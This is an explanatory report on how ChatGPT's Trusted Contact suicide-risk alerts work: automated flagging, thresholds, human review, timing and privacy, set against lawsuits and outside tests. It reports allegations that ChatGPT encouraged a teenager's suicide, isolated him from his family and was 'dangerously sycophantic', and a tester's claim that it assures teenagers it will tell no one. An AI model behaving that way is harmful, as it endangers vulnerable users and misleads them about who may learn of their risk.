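# How ChatGPT's Trusted Contact alerts work: automated detection, human review and privacy

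## What Trusted Contact is and why OpenAI built it

Trusted Contact is an optional safety feature in ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI chatbot. It lets an adult user name one other adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver, whom OpenAI may alert if the user appears to be at serious risk of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI began rolling it out on 7 May 2026 with the post *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

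Trusted Contact is meant to prompt someone who already knows the user to get in touch. The contact receives a short message that gives the general reason for concern and asks them to check in, but only after a trained person has reviewed the case. The contact never sees the conversation. The feature does not call an ambulance or a counsellor, and OpenAI's main help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, states that it is neither an emergency service nor a substitute for mental health care.

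### From invitation to alert

The process has six steps, two of them long before any crisis.

1. **Invitation.** The user enters one adult's details in ChatGPT's settings, and OpenAI sends that person an explanation of the role.
2. **Acceptance.** The person accepts within a week. The user is now an enrolled user, and the feature is active.
3. **Flag.** Automated systems monitor the user's conversations. A flag is their output when a conversation suggests a serious safety concern.
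4. **Notice.** ChatGPT shows the user a notice, which is a message that OpenAI may notify the trusted contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to that person first and suggests ways to begin.
5. **Review.** A reviewer, meaning a trained person on a small team, assesses the flagged conversation and decides whether to send an alert.
6. **Alert.** An alert is the message that the trusted contact receives after the review, by email, text message, WhatsApp or within ChatGPT.

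OpenAI calls such situations rare, so most enrolled users should never get beyond the second step. Users who get further receive a notice before the review, so they may learn of a possible alert that OpenAI then decides not to send. According to OpenAI, a user who has received no notice can assume that no conversation has gone to a reviewer and that no alert will follow.

Both the flag and the alert depend on whether there is a "serious safety concern", but OpenAI has published no detailed criteria for this. At launch, OpenAI described the concern in terms of users who discuss harming themselves, while its current help pages refer to suicide. The current wording is narrower, but it is unclear whether the threshold is too.

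Any system of this kind makes two sorts of mistake. A false alarm is a flag or alert about someone who is not at serious risk. A missed case is a person at serious risk about whom the systems raise no flag or OpenAI sends no alert. Precision is the share of flags or alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of people at serious risk whom the system catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten enrolled users are at serious risk and that OpenAI sends alerts about eight users, six of whom are among the ten. Precision is then six in eight, or 75%, and recall is six in ten, or 60%. Lowering the threshold for a flag would probably catch some of the four missed people but also worry more contacts for no reason.

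### Who can enrol, and how either side leaves

Trusted Contact is available in most countries and territories. Both the user and the contact must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. The feature works only on personal accounts, not in Business, Enterprise or Edu workspaces provided by an employer or university. Each account can have one trusted contact.

To enrol, a user needs the other person's full name and email address. *Adding and managing a trusted contact* recommends adding a phone number, though this is optional. OpenAI also recommends talking to the person beforehand and offers sample sentences. The contact does not need a ChatGPT account. *Being someone's trusted contact*, OpenAI's guide for people who receive an invitation, says several times that accepting does not make the contact responsible for the user's safety.

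An invitation expires after a week. If the invited person declines, does not answer or is ineligible, OpenAI tells the user that this person cannot be their trusted contact at present and suggests choosing someone else. The message does not give the reason, which spares the invited person some awkwardness. A user cannot re-invite someone who has declined, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*.

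Either side can withdraw later. A user can remove a contact in the settings, and the contact receives a brief message about it. A contact who wants to leave has to write to OpenAI's support team, and the removal can take up to a week, during which the contact could presumably still receive an alert. To change a contact's details, even just to correct a phone number, the user has to remove the person and send a new invitation, which the person must accept within a week. The user may therefore have no active contact for several days.

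### From a proposal to an adult feature

On 26 August 2025, before it launched Trusted Contact, OpenAI described ChatGPT's existing safeguards in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The safeguards for people at risk of suicide all operated inside the chat. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm instructions, reply with empathy and direct people to the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and the directory Find a Helpline elsewhere. OpenAI also admitted that these safeguards could become less reliable over long conversations.

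A small team already reviewed conversations involving threats against other people and could refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the privacy of ChatGPT conversations. A person at risk of suicide might therefore see a crisis line number, but nobody outside the conversation would learn of the risk.

In the same post, OpenAI floated two ways to involve someone the user knew. The first would make it easier for users to reach out themselves, for instance with one-click messages to saved contacts and suggested wording. The second would let users opt in to having ChatGPT contact a designated person on their behalf "in severe cases". Trusted Contact has elements of both. The notice, which suggests ways to start a conversation, comes from the first idea, and the alert comes from the second.

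OpenAI introduced alerts for parents of teenagers first. In September 2025 it listed connections to trusted contacts among its focus areas, alongside stronger protections for teens, and on September 29 it released those protections in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). A parent and a teenager could now link their accounts. If automated systems detected possible self-harm in the teenager's conversations, a small trained team would review the situation and contact the parent if it found signs of acute distress. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false alarms, but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent.

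In February 2026 OpenAI announced that a version of its parental alerts for adults would follow soon. In May it launched Trusted Contact, which it described as building on those alerts. The two features have different defaults but work in much the same way, with automated detection followed by human review and then a short message that contains no chat content.

When a parent and a teenager link their accounts, alerts are on by default, though the parent can opt out. For adults, alerts are off until the user has named someone and that person has agreed. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, in reply to a reporter, said it cannot notify anyone if a user in serious danger has not set the feature up.

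According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parental system covers teenagers only if they and a parent agree to link their accounts. Either side can end the link at any time, although the parent finds out if the teenager does so. The same document shows that parental alerts have since expanded to include signs of disordered eating and the permanent closure of an account over conversations about violence. The adult alerts remain limited to suicide.

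It makes sense to treat adults differently, because parents have a recognised responsibility for their children's safety, while adults can normally decide who learns about their mental health. A relative might also be the wrong person to tell, and only the user would know that. However, the opt-in rule leaves out every adult who has not enrolled, including those who would have welcomed an alert had they thought about it in time.

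When ChatGPT identifies the holder of a linked teen account as 18 or older, the link ends and the parental alerts stop. The parent does not automatically become a trusted contact, so the user has to send a new invitation. In South Korea, where users must be at least 19 to use Trusted Contact, the published age limits appear to leave some 18-year-olds with neither kind of alert.

### The lawsuits

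OpenAI developed Trusted Contact while a growing number of families were suing it. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, filed the first wrongful-death suit of this kind against the company. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), that it systematically isolated him from the people close to him. The isolation allegation is directly relevant to Trusted Contact, whose stated aim is to connect a user with such people.

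OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI called the death a tragedy in a November 2025 court filing and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It added that he had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. In a statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the parents' complaint included selected portions of his chats that needed more context.

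The parental alerts were, at least in part, a response to cases like this one, but they were not designed for adults. In November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven more suits, six of them on behalf of adults, as Fortune (2025) reported. Four of the seven people had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released an earlier model, GPT-4o, too soon and despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too ready to flatter and agree. At the end of January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Four weeks later OpenAI published *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The first half promised a trusted contact feature, and the second half, which began with the word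 "Separately", dealt with the litigation.

The timing suggests that the lawsuits may have led OpenAI to build Trusted Contact. OpenAI first raised the idea publicly on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued. It wrote then that it had meant to share more after its next major update, but that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had made it important to speak sooner. It is unclear whether those cases also led to the idea itself. OpenAI had another reason to act, because so many people were involved. NPR estimates from the company's data that more than a million users a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

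Lawsuits against OpenAI continued after the launch. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's death (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). On 14 October eight state attorneys general also filed suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, and that the harms they list include failing to discourage suicide. These remain allegations, and the coordinated California cases were still pending that month.

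### Who advised OpenAI

OpenAI names three sources of advice on the design of Trusted Contact. It says it worked closely with the American Psychological Association (APA), the leading scientific and professional organisation for psychology in the United States. The second source is the Global Physicians Network, OpenAI's own pool of more than 260 licensed physicians in 60 countries. The third is the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a smaller group of researchers. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the group's role as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy use of AI.

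In a statement for the launch, the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, described social connection as a strong protective factor in times of distress. He argued that choosing a trusted person in advance can make it easier to seek support while preserving the user's "choice and autonomy". This is the clearest expert argument on record for the opt-in design. The APA had earlier issued a health advisory warning people against using general-purpose chatbots as a substitute for a qualified professional, according to the University of Minnesota's *APA Health Advisory Warns Against Generative AI Chatbots for Mental Health Care*. Trusted Contact is at least consistent with that warning, because it directs users away from the chatbot and towards another person.

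Clinicians and psychologists contributed to the work, but OpenAI's launch post credits them only with general guidance, so readers cannot tell which rules came from them. Evans's argument is about social connection, on which there is a body of research, rather than alerts from a chatbot company, which were new. The APA also has a working relationship with OpenAI. In August 2026 the two announced further joint work, on young people's mental health, in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). The APA's support is a reason to think the idea is sensible, but it is not an independent test of whether the alerts work.

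## How the automated systems flag a conversation

OpenAI has said little about how Trusted Contact flags a conversation. In the launch post, OpenAI says its "automated monitoring systems" do this, and its help pages use a similar phrase. It has not disclosed a model, a threshold or an error rate.

OpenAI has written more about how it monitors its services in general. Its *Transparency & content moderation*, updated three days before the launch, lists classifiers and reasoning models among the tools for finding content that may break the law or the company's own rules. Confiding suicidal thoughts presumably breaks neither, so this list doesn't describe Trusted Contact. But Trusted Contact probably uses at least some of the same tools, since OpenAI would have little reason to build a separate set to examine the same conversations.

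The table lists the main components and where OpenAI says it uses each one.

| Component | What it does | Where OpenAI says it uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitoring systems | Flag conversations for review | Trusted Contact |
| Classifiers | Score content for signs of harm | Its services in general |
| Safety Reasoner, a reasoning model | Judges content against a written policy | Its services in general, including for self-harm |
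| Router | Moves sensitive conversations to a different model | ChatGPT's replies |
| Safety summaries | Carry context from earlier conversations into later ones | ChatGPT's replies |

### What the systems examine

OpenAI's help pages refer to flagging a "conversation", which suggests the systems analyze more than one message at a time. It is unclear how much of a long conversation they analyze, or whether they also use earlier conversations.

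It is also unclear which kinds of content can be flagged. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the company's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. However, the moderation model that OpenAI offers to outside developers accepts only text and images. Neither statement is about Trusted Contact, but the developer model's limits make voice conversations a possible gap.

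### How a classifier scores a message

A classifier is a model that sorts content into categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how developers usually build safety classifiers. People first label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, following a written policy. Training then adjusts the model until its output matches their labels. The finished classifier uses only the patterns that distinguished the two groups, without access to the policy itself. This makes it fast and cheap to run, but developers have to retrain it if the policy changes.

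The best-documented example is the classifier behind OpenAI's Moderation API, a free tool that developers use to check content in their own apps. OpenAI says it runs similar models on its own services. For each category of harm, the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no result. This report calls the yes-or-no result a moderation flag, to distinguish it from a flag in Trusted Contact.

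Three of the categories concern self-harm. One covers content that promotes or depicts it, another covers statements by people who are harming themselves or intend to, and the third covers content that encourages self-harm or gives instructions for it. All three count suicide and eating disorders as self-harm.

A score of 0.9 means the classifier is highly confident that the content belongs in the category, not that the writer has a 90% chance of coming to harm. A message can clearly belong in a self-harm category even when nobody is in danger. OpenAI warns developers that even a refusal or a careful, supportive reply can trigger a moderation flag if it discusses harmful content, and advises them to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic decisions.

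OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives some idea of how well the classifier works. On text, the classifier scored 0.841 for the general self-harm category, 0.826 for intent and 0.673 for instructions. These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves from catching almost nothing to catching everything. A perfect classifier would score 1, but a score of 0.841 does not mean that the classifier is right 84% of the time. The figures date from September 2024, when OpenAI tested the classifier on public data. They measure how well it recognises a type of content, which is easier than recognising a person at serious risk, as Trusted Contact has to do.

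### How a reasoning model applies a policy

OpenAI has an internal model for safety decisions called Safety Reasoner. It is a reasoning model, which is a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. It takes a written policy and the content to assess, and produces a line of reasoning and a verdict. OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

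The main advantage of a reasoning model is flexibility. Suppose its policy covers only explicit statements of intent, and clinicians advise OpenAI to include messages in which someone seems to be saying goodbye. Staff can add a sentence to the policy, whereas they would have to collect and label new examples to retrain a traditional classifier.

However, reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has accounted for as much as 16% of total computing in some product launches. Reasoning is also not always more accurate. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform the public version of its safety reasoning model. In two general tests of harmful content, the internal version scored about the same as the public one or only slightly better. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*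 gives the internal version's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one number, as 82.8% and 81.3%. The report's summary scores do not cover self-harm separately.

OpenAI therefore combines the two methods. For self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out any content that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. The company tunes the first stage for high recall, accepting many false alarms so that it misses little. OpenAI described this arrangement in October 2025, more than six months before Trusted Contact, and said its purpose was to decide how ChatGPT should respond.

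If Trusted Contact works in the same way, a classifier, a reasoning model and a human reviewer must each flag a conversation, in that order, before an alert goes out. The later stages can remove false alarms, but they cannot recover a conversation the classifier missed, so the recall of the whole system can be no higher than the classifier's.

### What a threshold does

Someone has to set the threshold at which a score leads to action. In an invented example, a user who is in serious danger but mentions it only briefly scores 0.35, one who has pasted in some bleak song lyrics scores 0.60, and one who is in danger and describes it openly scores 0.92.

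With a threshold of 0.9, the system flags only the third user and misses the first. Lowering it to 0.5 adds a false alarm for the song lyrics but still misses the first user. At 0.3, the system flags both people in danger and the lyrics. No threshold flags both people without also flagging the lyrics, because the lyrics score higher than the first user. Avoiding that error would take a better classifier or more information about the users.

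OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives". This trade-off is especially difficult because the conversations the systems are meant to detect are so rare.

The right threshold also depends on what happens when it is crossed. Showing someone a helpline number unnecessarily does little harm, whereas a flag in Trusted Contact leads to a stranger reading a private conversation. It would therefore make sense for OpenAI to set a higher threshold for the flag than for the helpline number. A reviewer will see the conversation if the user gets the notice, but not necessarily if a reply only includes a helpline number.

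Detection can also change which model answers the user, without anyone else learning of it. In October 2025, OpenAI described a router that detected signs of acute distress and moved the conversation to a model better suited to handle it.

OpenAI tells developers that they may need to recalibrate rules based on its moderation scores when it upgrades the underlying model, because the same message might then receive a different score. If Trusted Contact uses similar scores, its thresholds may also need recalibrating. Otherwise, an update could unintentionally make flags more or less common.

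### "Self-harm" or "suicide"

The launch post gives self-harm as the trigger for a flag, but OpenAI's current help page mentions only suicide. The difference could matter because many people who injure themselves do not intend to die. On a literal reading of the help page, a conversation about self-injury without suicidal thoughts would not be flagged.

The dates do not support the idea that OpenAI launched a broad feature and later narrowed it. OpenAI was already using the word "suicide" throughout the help page by 6 June 2026. *ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety*, in Tom's Guide, quotes a sample alert that shows the wording was in use by 23 May at the latest, about two weeks after the launch. The broad and narrow versions may well have existed side by side from the first day, written by different people for different readers.

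Some evidence suggests that the narrower wording reflects what OpenAI does. The sample alert tells the contact that the user "discussed suicide", which would be untrue and needlessly frightening if the conversation had been about self-injury alone. But OpenAI's moderation categories treat suicide as one form of self-harm, so the automated systems may look for all self-harm and leave reviewers to identify the conversations about suicide. OpenAI's guide for contacts describes the trigger as suicide but suggests how to ask about both suicide and self-harm.

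Both wordings also contain the phrase "serious safety concern", which may affect what the systems flag more than either noun does. Someone who enrols mainly because they injure themselves cannot tell from these documents whether an alert would ever go out, so it would be sensible for them to tell their contact about the self-injury directly.

### Why context matters

The same message can mean different things depending on what the user wrote before it. For example, asking ChatGPT who could look after their dog from next week is an ordinary question if the user has been discussing a holiday, but it may mean that they are preparing to end their life if they have just written that they feel like a burden and see no future for themselves.

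Context can also make a message less worrying. "I can't do this any more" sounds alarming on its own, but after ten messages about a tax form it most likely expresses frustration. A system that uses the whole conversation can therefore avoid some false alarms as well as some missed cases.

A classifier that scores each message separately would give the question about the dog the same low score both times. Better training would not solve this, because the relevant information is in a different message, so the system needs to assess more than one message at a time. OpenAI's publicly available safety reasoning models can assess full chats, but the company has not confirmed that Trusted Contact uses this technology.

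OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT itself to notice such connections. A spokesperson told NPR that the training covers indirect cues as well as open statements. However, that training applies to the model that writes the replies, and the systems that flag conversations may be separate from it.

### Safety summaries

The example becomes harder if the user describes their hopelessness on Monday and asks about the dog in a new conversation on Thursday, because the second conversation gives no cause for concern on its own.

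A week after OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) addressed this problem by introducing safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about earlier conversations that may be relevant to someone's safety. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, and ChatGPT can use them to respond more carefully in later conversations. OpenAI says it keeps them only for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious safety concern. They are separate from the general memory that ChatGPT uses to personalise its answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

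OpenAI tested the new measures in deliberately difficult simulations of high-risk conversations, counting how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. In long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses rose by 50%. In tests across several conversations, they rose by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. When the conversations were about harming other people, safe responses rose by 16% in the single-conversation tests and 52% in the tests across several conversations.

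These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after. A rise of 50% could take ChatGPT from 40% safe responses to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. Since the final rate cannot exceed 100%, the original rate in the long conversations was at most two-thirds, so ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of these tests. Real conversations are usually much easier, so this failure rate does not apply to them.

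In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries themselves scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. The lower factuality score matters because a mistake in a summary can affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later conversations. An average of 4.34 might mean that many summaries were slightly inaccurate, or that most were perfect and a few were badly wrong. OpenAI found that in everyday conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

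These results measure how well ChatGPT responds to the user, not how accurately conversations are flagged. ChatGPT might recognise that the question about the dog is worrying and reply with great care, while the monitoring systems don't flag the conversation and the trusted contact isn't alerted. The systems might also flag a conversation that ChatGPT handles badly. In the same post, OpenAI mentions connecting people with someone they trust, but it does not name Trusted Contact or say that the summaries help decide which conversations to flag. If they do, the added context and any factual errors in the summaries would also affect the flags.

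### Weaknesses that OpenAI has admitted

In August 2025 OpenAI disclosed that its safeguards had sometimes let through ChatGPT responses that they should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe the content was. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds. The same kind of error in Trusted Contact would cause it to miss a case, because the conversation's score would be too low to reach the threshold.

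The second weakness, the decline of safeguards in long conversations, is less directly relevant because it concerned the replies ChatGPT writes. A separate monitoring model would not necessarily decline in the same way, but it would have to detect a few worrying remarks that may be scattered among hundreds of ordinary ones.

OpenAI has since reported progress, mostly on the second weakness. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long and difficult conversations in which users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, where the danger is explicit. The tests of May 2026 involved risk that became clear only gradually, and ChatGPT had evidently still been doing much worse in those cases.

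OpenAI has published no results showing whether the new classifier thresholds worked, and the accuracy figures it gave developers in June 2026 were still those from 2024. In October 2025, it described detecting conversations with possible signs of suicide or self-harm as "an ongoing area of research".

### The messages flagged in the Raine case

The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death contains the most detailed public figures on how OpenAI's moderation tools scored one person's conversations. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), his parents allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, the month he died.

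Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the same figures from the lawsuit, so it does not confirm them independently. The parents say OpenAI's own systems recorded the figures at the time. But any developer can use the Moderation API, so some of the scores may come from a later analysis of the messages. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and, as Bloomberg Law reported, bases its defence on a full reading of the chat history.

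If the figures are right, the number of messages a system acts on depends heavily on its threshold. More than half of the flagged messages (196 of 377) scored 50% or less, and a system that acted only on scores above 90% would have acted on just 23. Still, 23 such messages from one person seem like ample reason for someone to look at the conversations.

Although the classifier had flagged content in Adam's conversations, nobody outside them received a warning, because OpenAI did not introduce parental alerts until five months after his death. If the alerts had existed and the family's accounts had been linked, his family might have received one.

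The complaint also describes an apparent failure of detection. On the day he died, Adam uploaded an image directly related to his plans, and according to his parents it scored 0% for self-harm risk. The Moderation API's self-harm categories accept images, so a text-only limit does not explain the score. A person who knew about the months of flagged messages would probably have understood the image at once.

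The steady rise in flagged messages was arguably a clearer warning than any single score. A system would have to count flagged messages across many conversations over several weeks to detect it. OpenAI has not said whether the systems behind Trusted Contact do this.

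## What happens between a flag and an alert

Two steps separate a flag from an alert: the notice to the user and the review.

### The notice to the user

The notice suggests ways to start a conversation and gives the user a chance to reach the contact before OpenAI does. The user can then explain what is wrong in their own words, which will make a later alert less of a shock to the contact. If the user would rather not reach out first, they at least know to expect a call from the contact.

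OpenAI promises that no conversation goes to review without a notice, but this promise probably covers only Trusted Contact. OpenAI staff also read conversations that may involve threats to other people, and the company's description of that work doesn't mention notifying users first. An enrolled user who has seen no notice can therefore conclude that nobody has reviewed their conversations for Trusted Contact, but someone at OpenAI may still have read them for another reason.

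The user may not see the notice in time. OpenAI has not said whether it also sends the notice by email or as a phone notification. If the notice appears only in ChatGPT, someone who closes the app right after sending the worrying message might not learn of the process until their contact calls.

ChatGPT's replies could add to the confusion. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families. Torney says ChatGPT will assure a teenager who talks about suicide that it won't tell anybody. His organisation was testing teen accounts, which have alerts for parents, so adults may get different replies. But if ChatGPT gave an enrolled user the same assurance, the notice would contradict it.

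### Whether the user can stop the process

OpenAI says users can always remove their trusted contact in the settings. Its launch post and main help page don't cover what happens if a user does this after receiving a notice. Removing the contact before the reviewer decides would presumably prevent the alert, since there would be nobody to send it to, but the review might still go ahead.

A user could not remove a contact discreetly, because the contact receives a message about it. A contact who knows that the user has been struggling may well ask why.

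OpenAI describes no other way to stop a review, such as a cancel button or a form for telling the reviewer that the flag was a mistake. A novelist whose draft chapter sets off a flag could explain in the chat that it is fiction, but might not know whether the reviewer would see the explanation. OpenAI also doesn't say that a review ends if the user follows its advice to call the contact, so the contact might hear from the user and then receive the alert anyway.

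There is a good argument for letting users cancel, since they chose to enrol and adults can normally withdraw consent whenever they like. But some people will have named a contact because they expect to refuse help when they most need it, and an easy way to cancel would defeat that purpose. Psychiatry has a similar problem with advance directives, in which patients set out while they are well how they want to be treated in a future crisis. OpenAI could ask users at enrolment whether they want to be able to cancel.

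OpenAI also does not say whether it tells the user the outcome. If the contact gets in touch, the user can guess that an alert went out. If the contact doesn't, the reviewer may have decided against an alert or may not have read the conversation yet, or the contact may not have seen the alert. A short message about the decision would settle this, but it would need careful wording, because someone in distress could easily take "we have decided not to notify your contact" to mean that their situation was not serious enough.

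### Who the reviewers are

OpenAI describes the reviewers as "a small team of specially trained people". The table sets out how little else it has disclosed about them.

| Question | What OpenAI has disclosed | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|---|
| How many reviewers are there? | The team is small | A small team may struggle at night or when many flags arrive at once |
| Who employs them? | Nothing | Staff and outside contractors may differ in training, pay and supervision |
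| Do they have clinical qualifications? | They have special training | A short course is very different from years of work with suicidal patients |
| Which languages do they read? | Nothing | Trusted Contact is available in most countries |
| Which written criteria do they apply? | The general phrase "serious safety concern" | Without detailed criteria, two reviewers may decide the same case differently |
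| How much of the chat do they see? | They review "the conversation" or "the situation" | Earlier conversations can change the meaning of a message |

Clinicians advised OpenAI on the feature's design, but the people who read the flagged conversations are not necessarily clinicians. Language is a particular concern because people often express despair in idioms. A reviewer who relies on machine translation could miss such an idiom or take an ordinary exaggeration literally.

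Under the published wording, a reviewer must determine that the conversation "may indicate" a serious safety concern before an alert goes out. That is a fairly low bar, since the reviewer does not need to be convinced that the user is in danger. It is also almost the same standard that OpenAI gives for the flag, so on paper the reviewer repeats the automated systems' check rather than applying a stricter test. Internal guidelines may well be more demanding.

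The size of the team limits the hours and languages it can cover. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before counting holidays and sick leave. Covering several languages around the clock would multiply that number.

The volume of conversations is also a constraint. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If one in a hundred of them had enrolled and a reviewer needed ten minutes per person (both figures are invented), reading all those conversations would take about 1,700 hours a week, the full-time work of more than 40 people. A small team can keep up only if few people have enrolled or if the automated systems pass on a small share of the conversations they check. Staffing may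 therefore influence where OpenAI sets the threshold for a flag, which affects how many people the system misses.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes OpenAI's reviewers as a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. OpenAI has not disclosed whether Trusted Contact has its own team or shares one with other safety work. If it shares one, reviewers would have to divide their attention between enrolled users' conversations and many others.

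### The one-hour target

When it launched Trusted Contact, OpenAI wrote that "we strive to review these safety notifications in under one hour". This is a goal, and OpenAI has not published figures on how long the reviews take, such as the share that took less than an hour.

It is also unclear whether the hour begins when the user sends the worrying message, when the systems flag it or when the case reaches the reviewers' queue. The target only covers the time until the review is finished, so it may take longer for the contact to receive the alert and notice it.

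Even a published average could hide long waits. If reviewers finish nine cases in 20 minutes each but a tenth, flagged at 2 a.m., takes 14 hours, the median is still 20 minutes and 90% of the reviews meet the target. Long waits are most likely when few reviewers are working, which may be when the user's friends and family are asleep. OpenAI would need to publish the longest waits as well as the typical ones.

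The best available evidence on speed comes from the parental alerts, which also go through human review. When OpenAI introduced them in September 2025, alerts were expected to reach parents hours after a flag, according to Hembree in *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death*. The following month, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that alerts in its own tests "frequently arrived over 24 hours later", which it considered too late in a real crisis.

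In a second test, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, linked a simulated child's account to a parent's inbox and recorded when alerts arrived. The typical alert came soon after the session, although the delay varied from day to day. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because some alerts can be very late even when the typical one is prompt. OpenAI may also have become faster between the two tests. Ersoz and colleagues also tested a wider range of content, including sexual material and health questions, so not all of their alerts concerned self-harm.

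By October 2026, OpenAI had made a firmer promise to parents. A representative told Tech Times UK that the company had "committed" to sending parental alerts in less than an hour once the accounts were linked. That commitment covers sending the alert, while the Trusted Contact target covers only the review. In August, Torney and Radesky had written in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI still needed to make public how long alerts take to reach parents.

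The latest tests did not settle the matter because they produced hardly any alerts. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, reports on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parents. Testers used these accounts to openly discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute concluded that the alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is.

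*Not safe for kids* (Fried, Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this, saying much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours. That does not settle the matter, since "several hours" could easily be longer than three. *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, so it is hard to dismiss the criticism as simple hostility.

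OpenAI attributes the linking delay to checks on the parent's identity, but describes Trusted Contact as active once the contact accepts. Users who enrol during a difficult week would still benefit from knowing whether it takes effect immediately.

When a parental alert fails to arrive, an outside tester cannot tell whether the systems raised no flag, a reviewer decided against an alert or the message was late. Trusted Contact should be easier to test, because the notice shows that the systems raised a flag. A tester could roughly estimate how long the review took by recording the time between the notice and the alert. But each test would take up a reviewer's time, possibly while a real case was waiting. OpenAI could avoid this by publishing its own records.

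### What human judgement can add

A person can often recognise an innocent explanation that software has missed. The user may be writing a crime novel, preparing a lecture on suicide prevention, worrying about a friend or describing a crisis they recovered from ten years ago. A reviewer who reads the surrounding messages can usually tell whether the user is in danger now. Similarly, OpenAI says it has people review possible threats of violence because automated systems can pick up worrying signals without fully capturing intent or nuance.

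The reviewer is still at a disadvantage compared with a doctor or a friend. A clinician assessing suicide risk can ask questions, listen to the person's voice and find out who is at home with them. OpenAI does not say that reviewers have any contact with the user, so they apparently have to decide from the text alone. The text may also be out of date by the time they read it, because someone who was desperate at midnight may be calmer or in greater danger an hour later.

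The flag itself is also likely to influence reviewers. They see only conversations that the automated systems have already marked as worrying, and people tend to give some weight to a computer's assessment. But if most flags turn out to be false alarms, reviewers may start to expect that the next one is harmless too. How much reviewers reduce the system's errors depends on which tendency is stronger.

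Experts sometimes disagree about how ChatGPT should respond in sensitive conversations. In work that OpenAI published in October 2025, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses to serious mental health situations. When clinicians rated the same response as desirable or undesirable, they agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. OpenAI described this agreement as "fair".

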